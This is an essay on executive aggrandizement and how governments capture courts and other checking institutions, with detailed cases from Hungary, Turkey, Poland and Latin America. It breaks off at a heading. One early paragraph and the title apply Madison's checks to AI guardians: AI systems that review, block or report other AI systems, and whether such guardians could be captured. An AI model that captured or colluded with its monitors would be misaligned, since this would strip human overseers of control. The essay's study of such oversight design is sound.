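# Executive aggrandizement through the capture of courts and other checking institutions, and whether AI guardians could be captured the same way

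## Separation of powers and executive aggrandizement

Executive aggrandizement is the step-by-step weakening of checks on executive power by an elected government, usually through legal channels. The term comes from Nancy Bermeo's article *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Governments in Turkey, Hungary, Poland, Venezuela and El Salvador did this after winning elections, using their majorities to make courts, prosecutors, auditors or electoral commissions less able to stop them. Many of those bodies kept their names and formal powers but were captured, meaning that the government they existed to check gained control of them.

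Most modern constitutions divide the work of the state among three branches, an arrangement called the separation of powers. A legislature makes the laws and approves spending. An executive, meaning a president or prime minister and the ministries, carries out the laws and commands the police and the army. Courts settle disputes under the law, and in many countries they can also strike down a statute or an order that conflicts with the constitution. The division is less strict in a parliamentary system, where the prime minister holds office because most of the legislature supports him or her. Those two branches usually act together, so the courts have to do more of the checking.

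Many countries have also created checking institutions outside the three branches. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that advises on elections and constitutions, calls them fourth-branch institutions. Its primer *Independent Regulatory and Oversight (Fourth-Branch) Institutions* describes them as politically neutral public bodies whose job is to protect the integrity of democratic government. Electoral commissions run elections, public service commissions keep the civil service professional and impartial, audit offices trace public money, and ombudsmen investigate complaints against officials.

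### Horizontal and vertical accountability

The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell wanted to understand countries that held fair elections but had few other restraints on their rulers. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, O'Donnell (1998) distinguished two ways of holding a government to account. Citizens exercise vertical accountability over their rulers, chiefly through elections. Horizontal accountability operates within the state, and exists where state agencies have the legal power, and are "factually willing and able", to act against unlawful conduct elsewhere in the state, through measures ranging from routine inspections to criminal charges or impeachment. Being willing and able is harder than having the legal power, and an anti-corruption office with strong legal powers can't meet that condition if its director owes the job to the president.

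Elections alone are not a sufficient check on a government, because they come only every few years and voters can punish only what they find out about. Elections also need people outside the government's control to count the votes and hear complaints, so a country that loses its horizontal checks can also lose the vertical check that elections provide. O'Donnell met many people who thought elections were enough. In the view he called "delegative", voters choose who governs, the winner runs the country as he or she sees fit, and voters who dislike the result choose someone else next time. People who hold this view see a court that blocks an elected president as a nuisance. Most of the officials who told him this were not corrupt, and he saw no sign that it troubled their conscience.

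*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) adds diagonal accountability, which comes from the press and civil society. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot penalize it. The paper also presents indices of each kind of accountability for 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016. The world average for horizontal accountability began its sustained rise only in the late 1980s and rose less than the averages for vertical and diagonal accountability, which the paper attributes to the time checking institutions need to develop after a change of regime. In many newer democracies, then, the checks between institutions are the least settled part of the system.

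Checking institutions also depend on one another. As O'Donnell pointed out, an oversight agency can rarely do much alone. Auditors may find that money is missing, but somebody has to prosecute and a court has to convict. A government that wants to escape the checks therefore doesn't need to take over all of them. If it controls the court, it can prevent convictions even while honest auditors keep reporting missing money.

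### Madison's mechanism

The classic argument about how to keep separated powers separate appeared in the Federalist essays, newspaper articles written to win support for the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison argued from experience that writing each branch's limits into a constitution was not enough. He called such limits "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution had declared the three departments separate, yet its judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some depended on it to stay in office. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature had decided matters that belonged to the courts and habitually directed the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the state's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that legislators had altered judicial salaries fixed by the constitution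 and had repeatedly taken cases away from the judges.

Madison set out his remedy five days later, in *The Federalist 51* (1788). (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. An ambitious judge or senator wants a powerful office, and so has a selfish reason to resist attacks on its powers. The remedy therefore does not require virtuous officeholders. Madison still regarded elections as the primary control on government, and the rivalry between branches as one of the "auxiliary precautions".

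The motive is of little use to officeholders who cannot safely act on it, so Madison added conditions. Members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. They should not depend on another branch for their pay, or their independence in everything else "would be merely nominal". They also need a legal means of defense. Because the legislature is naturally the strongest branch in a republic, he wanted it split into two chambers and the weaker executive strengthened, perhaps with some form of veto.

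Madison then made an exception for judges, and much court capture exploits it. Because judging takes special qualifications, he accepted that the other branches might choose the judges, and he relied on permanent tenure to "destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever had appointed them. This arrangement is sensible as long as the tenure holds and vacancies come up at a normal rate. A government that can retire judges early, or create new seats and fill them, can appoint judges without being limited by that safeguard. The mechanism also assumes that officeholders care more about their office than about their party, which is doubtful wherever a party decides who gets the next office.

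Madison's design now interests some people who work on AI safety. AI systems do more and more work that nobody has time to check in full. One response is an AI guardian, a second AI system with authority to review, block or report what the first one does. The guardian must also be checked, so some propose using several that watch one another, on the model of separated powers. Whether that would work depends on Madison's conditions, beginning with who appoints the guardians and who can replace them.

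### What the term covers

Bermeo defines executive aggrandizement as a process in which elected executives "weaken checks on executive power one by one" through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge the executive's preferences. The process is slow and doesn't involve ousting the executive. She treats the legal form of the changes as the defining feature. Each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a lawful decree from a freely elected official, so the government can present it as the voters' will.

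Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and raised its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 parliament let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges and control the board that disciplines judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

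Some writers use a broader definition. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* (2023) includes interference with the independence of the civil service, on the grounds that voters judge governments partly by official statistics and that an incumbent who controls public jobs can use them to stay in power. Both points seem right, but civil servants work under the executive in a way that judges and auditors do not, so shielding them needs a separate justification. The narrower definition, which covers only bodies with authority to review, block or punish executive actions, is easier to apply.

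Bermeo distinguished aggrandizement from several other kinds of backsliding, including military coups and self-coups. In a military coup, soldiers illegally remove the executive, as the Thai army did in May 2014. In a self-coup, the elected executive stays in office and discards the constitution all at once. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, and she saw aggrandizement taking their place. But self-coups have not disappeared. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, describe how President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament in 2021. Saied ignored the Tunisian judges who protested and ruled against him, whereas an aggrandizing executive would rather have a court that rules in his favor.

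Election-day fraud falsifies the vote. In Venezuela in 2024, unofficial results showed Nicolás Maduro losing the presidency by a wide margin, and he refused to accept them. Strategic manipulation happens long before election day and seldom obviously breaks the law. In Benin, after Patrice Talon became president in 2016, the legislature passed election laws that hindered opposition parties, and the country voted in 2019 with no real opposition.

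The border between manipulation and aggrandizement is blurry. Bermeo lists the packing of electoral commissions under manipulation, but an electoral commission is also a checking institution, and Benin's election laws stood because the Constitutional Court approved them. She says the two forms often go together. Probably the most useful difference is that manipulation targets the next election, while aggrandizement targets anyone who could object before then.

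### Two hard cases

A popular president can gain more power with the voters' approval, as Rafael Correa did in Ecuador. He won the presidency in 2006, although his party held no seats in the legislature. He called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent voted in favor; 64 percent approved the constitution in 2008. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over lawmaking. Poverty and inequality then fell further than they ever had. Correa also had reasons besides ambition for wanting a more secure presidency, since a combination of protest, hostile media and decisions by legislators and judges had forced each of his three elected predecessors out of office early.

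Bermeo counts this as aggrandizement because her definition includes the claim to a democratic mandate. A defender of Correa could object that if winning the vote is no defense, no one could ever reform a bad court or a corrupt congress. The objection has some force. Bermeo concedes that the institutions under attack are not always democratic themselves, and that healthy democracies change their election and media laws all the time. Brookings likewise cautions that not every expansion of presidential authority is a problem, and Madison himself wanted the executive strengthened.

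A referendum is better judged by what it changed than by how many people voted for it. One that gives a president a bigger budget or a new ministry enlarges executive power, but other institutions can still block misuse of that power. One that lets the president choose the judges who will hear the next case against the government weakens a check. It is arguable whether Correa's first referendum did so. His 2011 referendum is a much clearer case because, as Riedl and colleagues note, he used an omnibus package of questions to gain further control over the judiciary.

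El Salvador is an even clearer case. On May 1, 2021, President Nayib Bukele used a newly won supermajority in the legislature to replace the judges on the country's top court. Bukele was enormously popular, but that has no bearing on whether anyone could still overrule him. LASA Forum's *Future-Proofing Authoritarianism Through Constitutional Means* dates the end of Salvadoran democracy to that point, more than four years before the constitutional amendments that alarmed outside observers in 2025. The definition of aggrandizement doesn't require democracy to have ended, so replacing the court qualifies even if the country remained a democracy for some time afterwards.

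In the other hard case, Peru, the executive is the victim. Rodrigo Maruy's *Constitutionally Anti-constitutional* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes how Peru's parliament has impeached four presidents since 2020 and taken control of most of the bodies that might restrain it. Parliament removed two members of the board that appoints judges and prosecutors. Its dominant coalition picked the heads of the Constitutional Court, the ombudsman's office and the audit office. It also amended the constitution to create a Senate, due to start work in July 2026, with power to choose and dismiss Constitutional Court judges. *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* (Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce, 2025) treats this as a separate path away from democracy. It argues that a fragmented congress took the power that Peru's weak presidents left, whereas scholars had tended to see conflict between presidents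 and congresses as beneficial because it kept presidents weak.

Madison feared the legislature more than any other branch. He described it as "drawing all power into its impetuous vortex" and quoted Jefferson's remark that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. His fear is closer to Bermeo's than it looks, because the most common route to executive aggrandizement, according to Riedl and colleagues, runs through a legislature that the leader's disciplined party controls, as in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and India. In these cases the legislature dismantles the checks and the executive gains the power, whereas in Peru the power stayed in parliament.

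Judges and prosecutors can also lead the erosion. In Guatemala they did much of the damage from 2017 onward, as part of a wider coalition of politicians and business interests seeking protection from corruption cases. The coalition kept the main opposition parties out of the 2023 presidential race but still lost to Bernardo Arévalo, a little-known anti-corruption candidate. *On 'Horizontal' and 'Vertical' Accountability in Present-Day Latin America* (Couso, 2017) makes a different complaint, that politics in parts of the region has become so judicialized as to approach a "government of the judges". Judges who overreach on their own account have not been captured and, if anything, are too independent.

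Neither Peru nor Guatemala fits the definition of executive aggrandizement, and stretching the term to include them would only make it vaguer. Peru's Constitutional Court is still captured, because parliament controls who sits on the court that reviews its laws. Elected executives capture courts most often, but any body that chooses the judges who review it can do so too.

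## What it means to capture a court, and how it is done

A government has captured a court once it can count on the rulings it wants in the cases it cares about, even though the court keeps its formal powers. The judges may still decide thousands of other cases honestly.

Governments can also escape a court without capturing it. They can abolish it or suspend it, as Boris Yeltsin did with Russia's Constitutional Court in 1993. They can ignore its rulings, as Saied did in Tunisia, or weaken it by cutting its budget or the range of cases it may hear. These methods reduce resistance, but they don't supply judges who will rule in the government's favor. *Schrödinger's Judiciary* (Vincze, 2024) describes how Hungary's government moved from weakening its Constitutional Court to using it. Until 2014 the government was in open conflict with the court and cut its powers. From 2015 it increasingly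 asked the court to settle sensitive questions, always got the answer it hoped for, and gave the court some new powers.

Ordinary appointments give a government influence too. Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, recall that Franklin Roosevelt lost his 1937 fight to enlarge the US Supreme Court but still named seven of its nine justices by the end of 1941, because others had died or retired. Because the justices had life tenure, he could not punish one who later disappointed him. But a party that governs for twenty years may lawfully fill every seat, and its judges may be as compliant as those on a packed court. The only useful test then is whether they ever rule against the government on something it badly wants.

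Scholars use several related terms. Tiede (2024), in *Judicial Backsliding … and resurgence*, uses "judicial backsliding" for any process in which elected executives reduce the independence of courts, whether by weakening or capturing them. Sobreira, in *How Courts Die*, prefers "taming" because people tame an animal in order to use it, but may capture something and never use it. That distinction is fair as a point about words, but a government benefits from controlling a court even when it asks for nothing, because the judges no longer object.

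### Independence on paper and in practice

Judicial independence is set out in rules, such as fixed terms, secure pay and a selection process that no single party controls, but in practice it depends on whether a judge can rule against the government in an important case and still have a career. O'Donnell's condition that agencies be "factually willing and able" to act concerns this practical independence, which capture removes while leaving many of the formal rules in place.

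Hungary's government says its judiciary is in excellent shape, while critics call it captured. Vincze thinks both can be true. The few cases that matter to a government are disputes over elections and referendums, the media, and public contracts, along with some high-profile prosecutions for economic crime. In Hungary, most of these arise in the capital, where the central offices are. Independent judges can decide everything else without interference, and the government may even want them to, for the sake of appearances. A high rate of rulings against the state in routine tax or planning cases would therefore be weak evidence against capture.

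Unwritten practice also affects how well the written rules hold, so two countries with the same statute on judges can have very different courts. Šipulová and Kosař (2024), in *Decay or Erosion?*, find that informal institutions matter both when an executive attacks the courts and when the courts decline from within.

### Changing who sits on the court

Court packing is the most direct way to take control of a court. Kosař and Šipulová define it more broadly than Americans usually do, as any change in the membership of an existing court that is irregular, that someone actively brings about, and that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. A change is irregular if it is contrary to constitutional norms already in place, including unwritten ones. Donald Trump's appointment of Brett Kavanaugh after Anthony Kennedy resigned was regular, even though it shifted the court. His appointment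 of Amy Coney Barrett just before the 2020 election is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the United States has a convention against confirming a justice in an election year without support from both parties.

Their definition of packing does not depend on motive or on what the new judges do afterwards, so a court can be packed without being captured if the appointees rule independently. Packing in this sense is also not always illegitimate. Hardly anyone objected, for example, when post-communist countries purged their judges after 1989.

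Kosař and Šipulová sort the techniques into three strategies. Expanding the court is the most common, perhaps because it looks compatible with the rule of law. The sitting judges keep their seats, but their share of the votes falls. Carlos Menem expanded Argentina's Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, and Argentines came to call the result his "automatic majority". Hugo Chávez expanded Venezuela's from twenty to thirty-two and placed the new judges to give himself a majority on every panel, including the one for elections.

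Emptying the court removes opponents without immediately replacing them. Governments rarely abolish seats openly because doing so is hard to justify to the public. Nearly every example reversed an earlier expansion, as when Argentina returned to five judges in 2006. More often, governments empty a court temporarily by blocking appointments. Czech president Václav Klaus severely restricted the Constitutional Court between 2003 and 2005 by declining to nominate candidates, although Kosař and Šipulová admit that calling this court packing is controversial. A court president friendly to the government can also sideline individual judges, as in Poland, where one put her deputy on compulsory leave for the last months of his term.

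The third strategy, swapping, replaces sitting judges and leaves the size of the court alone. It has the most variants:

- Lowering the retirement age removes many judges under a rule that looks neutral. Bangladesh did it in 1977, from sixty-five to sixty-two, and Hungary's cut from seventy to sixty-two freed 274 posts.
- Impeachment, disciplinary charges and criminal prosecution remove judges one at a time. Sri Lanka's government impeached its chief justice in 2013.
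- Threats can produce a resignation. In 2004 Chávez got three judges of the electoral panel to leave by threatening them with removal or prosecution.
- So can a better job. Arthur Goldberg left the US Supreme Court in 1965 to become ambassador to the United Nations, and President Johnson gave the seat to a close friend, Abe Fortas.
- An outgoing government may fill seats before they fall vacant, as Poland's did in 2015.
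- Some regimes use violence. An assassin shot Babacar Sèye, vice-president of Senegal's Constitutional Council, when the council was about to verify election results.

A ruler who already has loyal judges may want to keep them longer, a practice Patrick Leisure and David Kosař call court-hoarding. Sobreira gives the example of Hungary, where parliament abolished the retirement age for constitutional judges once most of them were loyal to the government.

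Changing who selects the judges works more slowly. Hungary's parliament used to nominate constitutional judges through a committee on which every party had the same number of members. After 2010 this was no longer so, and the government could choose judges without the opposition's consent. *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede 2024) describes a 2024 reform in Mexico that removes thousands of judges and has voters elect their successors, with few requirements of expertise. How fast a new selection rule takes effect depends on vacancies. Suppose a court of nine has three friendly judges, one seat falls vacant each year, and the government now fills every vacancy. The government gets a majority in two years if unfriendly judges leave first, and in five if the three friendly judges do.

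### Counting the seats

The number of judges a government has to add, remove or replace follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a court has N judges, of whom k are friendly, meaning they reliably vote with the government. Assume that every judge votes, a simple majority decides, and all new appointees are friendly.

If a government with *k* votes on a court of *N* judges adds *a* seats, it has *k* + *a* votes out of *N* + *a*. That is a majority when 2(*k* + *a*) > *N* + *a*, or *a* > *N* − 2*k*. If it removes *r* unfriendly judges, it has *k* votes out of *N* − *r* and needs *r* > *N* − 2*k*. If it replaces *s* unfriendly judges, it has *k* + *s* votes out of *N* and needs *s* > (*N* − 2*k*)/2. The threshold for replacement is half as high because each replacement both removes an unfriendly vote and adds a friendly one.

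| Method | Number needed | With nine judges, three friendly | Friendly judges afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add seats | more than N − 2k | 4 | 7 of 13 |
| Remove unfriendly judges | more than N − 2k | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Replace unfriendly judges | more than (N − 2k)/2 | 2 | 5 of 9 |

Replacing judges takes the fewest new appointments, but it is usually the hardest method politically because it means removing a sitting judge. This may be why lowering the retirement age is attractive, because it creates vacancies without accusing any judge of wrongdoing.

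The formulas also show how much each plan relied on allies already on the court. Roosevelt's bill would have given him six new seats on a court of nine, enough for a majority if two sitting justices sided with him. Menem added four seats to a court of five and needed one ally among the original members. Viktor Orbán also added four, but to a Hungarian court of eleven, so he would have needed four allies among the sitting judges for the new seats to give him a majority. That court took about three years to capture. A single seat can be enough when a party is just short of a majority. When one member of Poland's fifteen-judge tribunal resigned in January 2017, the governing party filled the seat and went from seven judges to eight.

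When a court decides in panels, N is the size of the relevant panel, which may be much smaller than the whole court. A government can also gain a good deal without reaching a majority. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government that has five of thirteen judges and adds two, giving it seven of fifteen. It is still one short of a majority. But suppose that striking down a law takes three-fifths of all the judges. On the old court that meant eight votes, which the eight other judges could supply. On the new court it means nine, so those eight can no longer strike down a law without the vote of a friendly judge.

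### Changing what the judges can do

Other methods leave a court's members in place and limit what they can do. Jurisdiction stripping removes subjects or types of case from the court's reach, and restricting who may bring a case can have a similar effect. Sobreira recounts two failed attempts. In 1971 Indira Gandhi, with 352 of the 518 seats in India's parliament, changed the constitution to keep certain matters from the Supreme Court. In 1973 the judges responded with the "basic structure" doctrine, which holds that even a constitutional amendment may not destroy the constitution's essential elements. In 2023 Israel's government passed an amendment that barred the Supreme Court from assessing whether government actions were reasonable, and the court struck it down early in 2024. Both courts still had independent judges, who were able to defend their jurisdiction.

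Raising the quorum, the minimum number of judges who must take part, can stop a court from sitting. A court of N judges with a quorum of q cannot sit once N − q + 1 judges are absent. A court of nine with a quorum of six stops when four are missing. If the quorum rises to seven, three absences are enough, so the government's three judges in the example above could halt the court by staying at home. Empty seats have the same effect as absences. Poland's government raised the quorum for its Constitutional Tribunal when the tribunal was already short of judges, and would have paralyzed it if the tribunal had not invalidated the law. Raising the voting threshold similarly makes it easier to block decisions. If striking down a law takes t votes, N − t + 1 friendly judges can always save it.

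Whoever controls a court's president may not need a majority of its judges if the president decides which judges hear which cases. Hungary's parliament now elects the president of the Constitutional Court, whom the judges used to choose from among themselves. The president assigns the cases, and according to Vincze the most sensitive ones overwhelmingly go to the president. Assigning cases at random can fail to prevent this kind of control. After criticism from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, Hungary's Supreme Court stopped handpicking the judges who settle conflicting interpretations of the law. It set up two chambers of twenty-one members each and divided the cases between them at random. The members did not have to be specialists in the subject, so only a handful could discuss any given case seriously, and the chair could dominate.

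Governments can pressure sitting judges through discipline and pay. Polish judges faced disciplinary proceedings for referring questions to the European Union's Court of Justice, and one for wearing a T-shirt with the word "Constitution" at an independence celebration. Such cases may intimidate other judges even if they end in acquittal. Less visibly, a Hungarian court president can load a judge with urgent or bulky cases shortly before that judge's evaluation. The court presidents themselves receive higher salaries and often bonuses from the official who oversees them. More crudely, President Melgarejo of Bolivia stopped paying the Supreme Court until everyone except the chief justice resigned.

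Finally, a government can refuse to carry out a ruling, or refuse to publish it where rulings must be published to take legal force, as Poland's government did in 2016. Kosař and Šipulová think open disobedience damages the regime's own legitimacy. It makes most sense as a temporary measure, until the government has its own judges on the court and few rulings go against it.

### Why a ruler keeps the court

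Landau and Dixon (2020), in *Abusive Judicial Review*, explain what a government would lose by abolishing a court instead of capturing it. Opposition politicians and foreign governments often accept a court's decision even when they dislike it, because they presume that judges act on legal grounds. A president who simply ignores a term limit may face protests at home and sanctions abroad. If the constitutional court finds that the limit was invalid all along, critics have to argue about law, and many will let the matter drop. Courts are also now an expected part of a respectable constitution. The share of constitutions providing for judicial review rose from 38 percent in 1951 to 83 percent in 2011.

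Landau and Dixon define abusive judicial review as judging that intentionally undermines the minimum core of electoral democracy, meaning free and fair elections and some independent checks on the government. In the weak form, judges uphold government actions that undermine this core, while in the strong form they undermine it themselves. After the opposition won Venezuela's legislature in 2015, the Supreme Court nullified the legislature's powers in a series of decisions. In Nicaragua in 2009, the Supreme Court removed presidential term limits from the constitution. The court's president gave formal notice of the vote after working hours, when the other judges had gone home, and only judges affiliated with the country's president heard about it informally. Substitutes loyal to the government replaced the missing judges.

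The definition requires both a serious antidemocratic effect and intent, which is often hard to establish. Between 2005 and 2015, Thailand's constitutional judges annulled an election, removed three prime ministers and disqualified the country's largest party. The army also staged coups in 2006 and 2014. Some observers call the rulings a judicial coup. Others think the judges honestly but mistakenly believed that the populist leader Thaksin Shinawatra was the greater danger to the constitution. Irregular procedure, as in Nicaragua, is better evidence of bad faith than a bad result is, but coercion may leave no trace in the record. When Burundi's Constitutional Court allowed the president another term in 2015, outsiders learned of the alleged death threats only after the decision, from a judge who had fled. Tushnet (2021), reviewing a later book by the same two scholars, found some of their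 arguments mistaken or overstated, but still productive.

A captured court lends little legitimacy to a ruler's actions if its judges plainly do as they are told. Landau and Dixon therefore expect the more effective abusive rulings to be fairly well reasoned and orthodox in style. For the same reason, a government has some interest in losing cases when the loss would do it little harm.

Packing also appeals to a government that expects to lose power someday. Judicial independence protects the new judges, so a successor who wants to remove them will have to do something that looks like packing.

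### Autocratic legalism, the Frankenstate and constitutional hardball

Most of the methods above can be carried out by statute or constitutional amendment, and three terms describe what is wrong with doing so. The first is autocratic legalism. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) applies the term to leaders who win elections and then use that mandate to "dismantle by law the constitutional systems they inherited". The warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader. A leader who uses law for this purpose is a legalistic autocrat whether or not the attempt succeeds. Scheppele's *Rights into Structures* (2025) contrasts such leaders with twentieth-century authoritarians, who consolidated power through mass violations of human rights.

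Scheppele had earlier coined "Frankenstate" for the kind of state that can result. In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), she argued against judging governments by checklists, which examine rules one at a time. Each rule may well exist in some healthy democracy, but the harm comes from combining them, as with the parts of Frankenstein's monster. Her historical example, as the journal *Governance* summarizes it, is Germany's Weimar constitution, which let the president dissolve a deadlocked parliament and then declare a state of emergency. Either power is defensible alone, but a president with both could rule by emergency powers with no parliament sitting to object.

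A party can capture a court by combining rules that are each found in other democracies. Many democracies let politicians choose constitutional judges, many have a compulsory retirement age, and in some a court's president assigns the cases. A party that introduces all three at once can retire its opponents, name their successors and send those successors the cases that matter. Poland's government defended its judicial reforms by claiming that each one came from some other member of the European Union. Orbán and Erdoğan confused their critics by adding judges to their constitutional courts while also widening the courts' jurisdiction. The extra cases gave a plausible reason for the extra judges, so observers could not tell whether the court was getting help or losing its independence.

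Constitutional hardball is the mildest and oldest of the three ideas. Mark Tushnet introduced it in 2004 to describe political moves that are clearly within existing constitutional law but strain the unwritten norms politicians have usually followed. In Sobreira's example, Brazil's Congress raised the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from seventy to seventy-five in 2015, which deprived President Dilma Rousseff of several appointments. Her party would otherwise have chosen ten of the eleven judges. Congress was blocking a rival, and it gained no control over any judge.

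Hardball is therefore a single move, which any party can make for ordinary advantage. Autocratic legalism is a program that a leader pursues over years, and the Frankenstate is the set of institutions that such a program may leave behind. An autocratic legalist who can amend the constitution may not need hardball, because he or she can write the new norms instead. The three also require different evidence. Identifying hardball requires knowing a country's customs. Identifying autocratic legalism requires following a series of reforms and asking whom each one weakened, and identifying a Frankenstate requires understanding how the rules work together.

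Contributors to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* argue that this vocabulary leaves out too much, because in some countries ideology is central and the leader captures the state to remake society according to it. Scheppele replies that promoting an ideology is separate from building an autocracy by law. Her distinction seems more useful for studying courts, since Chávez on the left and Orbán on the right both enlarged a top court and filled the new seats with their own supporters.

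## Hungary from 2010: capture by a party that could rewrite the constitution

Hungary's government captured the Constitutional Court in about three years, mostly through steps that were constitutional at the time. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's conservative party, held enough seats in parliament to amend the constitution whenever it blocked the party's plans.

The Constitutional Court had been one of the strongest in Europe. Halmai's *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary* describes how the negotiators who ended communist rule in 1989 let anyone ask the court to review a law, even if the law didn't affect them. Such petitions, called *actio popularis*, led the court to abolish the death penalty. Parliament had only one chamber, which also chose the prime minister, so the court was the main check on both.

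### Two-thirds of the seats

In the April 2010 election, Fidesz and its small Christian Democrat partner won 52.7 percent of the list vote. The election law favored the largest party so that it could form a stable government, and it gave the two parties 263 of 386 seats, or 68.1 percent. Strict proportionality would have given them a little over 200. A single two-thirds vote could change any part of the constitution, and that required 258 seats, five fewer than they held. Scheppele (2013), testifying before the US Helsinki Commission, called the combination of this election law and this amendment rule the old system's Achilles' heel.

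Hungarian politicians had seen part of the danger in 1995, when an earlier government with two-thirds of the seats added a rule that four-fifths of parliament had to agree before anyone could start drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds majority could repeal this rule, and Fidesz did so a month into its term.

Fidesz then ended the parties' equal representation on the committee that nominated constitutional judges. The new committee reflected each party's share of seats in parliament, so Fidesz controlled both the nomination and the two-thirds vote that followed. The old rule did have a fault, since the parties had failed for two years to agree on anyone for two vacancies on the court. Fidesz filled both at once. One went to István Stumpf, who, according to the Constitutional Court of Hungary's *István Stumpf* page, had led the Prime Minister's Office in Orbán's first government. The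 opposition lacked the votes to stop any of this, and the court had long held that it could not review constitutional amendments.

### The tax ruling

The first open conflict was over a 98 percent tax that parliament imposed in July 2010 on severance payments above two million forints (about $9,000) to people leaving public jobs. The tax applied even to payments already made that year. The government said its predecessor had used such payments to reward loyalists, but the tax also fell on teachers and doctors who had served for decades.

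The majority expected objections to the tax's retroactive effect, so it first amended the constitution to allow retroactive taxes on income gained "against good morals", according to Szente and Gárdos-Orosz in *Judicial deference or political loyalty?*. In October the court unanimously struck the tax down anyway, reasoning that a lawful payment could not be immoral in this sense. The government responded the same day with an amendment to remove budget and tax laws from the court's review. The court could still hear a challenge based on life and human dignity, personal data, freedom of conscience and religion, or citizenship, but tax laws seldom infringe any of these. Parliament also passed the tax again and extended it back five years.

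In May 2011 the judges used their remaining jurisdiction to rule that the tax's retroactive reach of five years violated human dignity, but they let the tax stand for the current tax year. They could also have ruled the amendment itself unconstitutional, but in July 2011 a majority held that the court had no authority over amendments.

Halmai thinks the judges' refusal doomed judicial review. He also reports a German critic's reply that a court should not abandon its settled view when its own powers are at stake. The critic has a point, because a court that enlarges its powers to save itself looks self-interested. And as Halmai concedes, a bolder ruling would not have saved the court, because Fidesz was about to replace the whole constitution.

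The restriction affected much more than severance pay. In 2011 the state took over the savings in private pension funds without compensation, and the court did not review the measure. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, reports an estimate that annulling the takeover would have raised the budget deficit from three percent of national income to about seven. The government had promised that the limit on review would be brief, but the new constitution kept it for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income.

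### Fifteen judges and a new constitution

In spring 2011 parliament raised the number of constitutional judges from eleven to fifteen. Fidesz filled the four new seats and one that had fallen vacant, and the five judges took office in September. They got twelve-year terms, while those already sitting kept their nine-year terms. The official reason for the enlargement was the extra work of hearing individuals' complaints against court judgments. Such complaints now account for more than nine-tenths of the court's decisions, but the extra work does not explain why one party had to choose all the new judges.

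Parliament adopted the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011. Fidesz drafted it in secret and allowed a month for debate. The two democratic opposition parties boycotted the proceedings, there was no referendum, and a president named by Fidesz signed the text. It took effect on January 1, 2012.

The Fundamental Law ended *actio popularis*, the rule that let any citizen ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. At first only the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament (97) could ask for review of a law that had not yet harmed anyone in particular. The Socialists and the green party LMP had 75 members between them, so they needed the far-right party Jobbik. In practice that left the ombudsman, who had 35 petitions before the court in 2012. The court decided eleven of them that year and upheld six. Parliament cancelled several hundred petitions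 that citizens had filed under the old rule, so the court never ruled on them.

In *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, Spuller considers the end of *actio popularis* justified. Most democracies do without it, as Halmai accepts. Scheppele pointed out that the United States also limits who may challenge a law, but has further checks in its second chamber, separately elected president and state governments, none of which Hungary had. People who can challenge a law only after it has injured them can rarely challenge one on, say, how the state appoints judges.

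### The Fourth Amendment

In 2012 the older judges still held a narrow majority, which they used to strike down laws that punished homeless people for living in public places and that defined the family as a married couple and their children. At the end of December they annulled much of the Transitional Provisions, a text that parliament had passed a year earlier and declared to be part of the constitution. The judges held that parliament could not add permanent rules to the constitution that way. They also suggested for the first time that they might examine the content of future amendments.

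On March 11, 2013, parliament passed the Fourth Amendment. It put most of the annulled rules into the constitution itself, cancelled the authority of every ruling from before 2012, and barred the court from reviewing amendments on anything but procedural grounds.

For example, in July 2011 parliament passed a law giving itself the power to decide which religious groups counted as churches. The court annulled the law that December on procedural grounds. A week later parliament put the rule into the Transitional Provisions. The court annulled it there in December 2012, and in February 2013 it struck down the matching parts of the church statute. Within days the rule was in the draft of the Fourth Amendment, where the court could not annul it.

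The government called the amendment a technicality. Justice minister Tibor Navracsics told the Council of Europe that nobody should overestimate its novelty, and the Fidesz politician József Szájer told the US Helsinki Commission that it was "basically a copy-paste exercise" done at the court's request. Halmai answers that the court made no such request and said only that parliament must use the amendment procedure if it wanted a rule in the constitution. The amendment also did more than copy the annulled text, because it added a ban on reviewing constitutional amendments.

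Parliament passed the Fourth Amendment about three weeks before Fidesz's judges became a majority on the Constitutional Court. Scheppele counted nine Fidesz choices in three years, but one had already retired, so the party did not have the eight sitting judges needed for a majority until April 2013. In May the court rejected the ombudsman's challenge to the amendment. At the end of that year parliament abolished the age limit of seventy for constitutional judges.

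### Did the rulings change?

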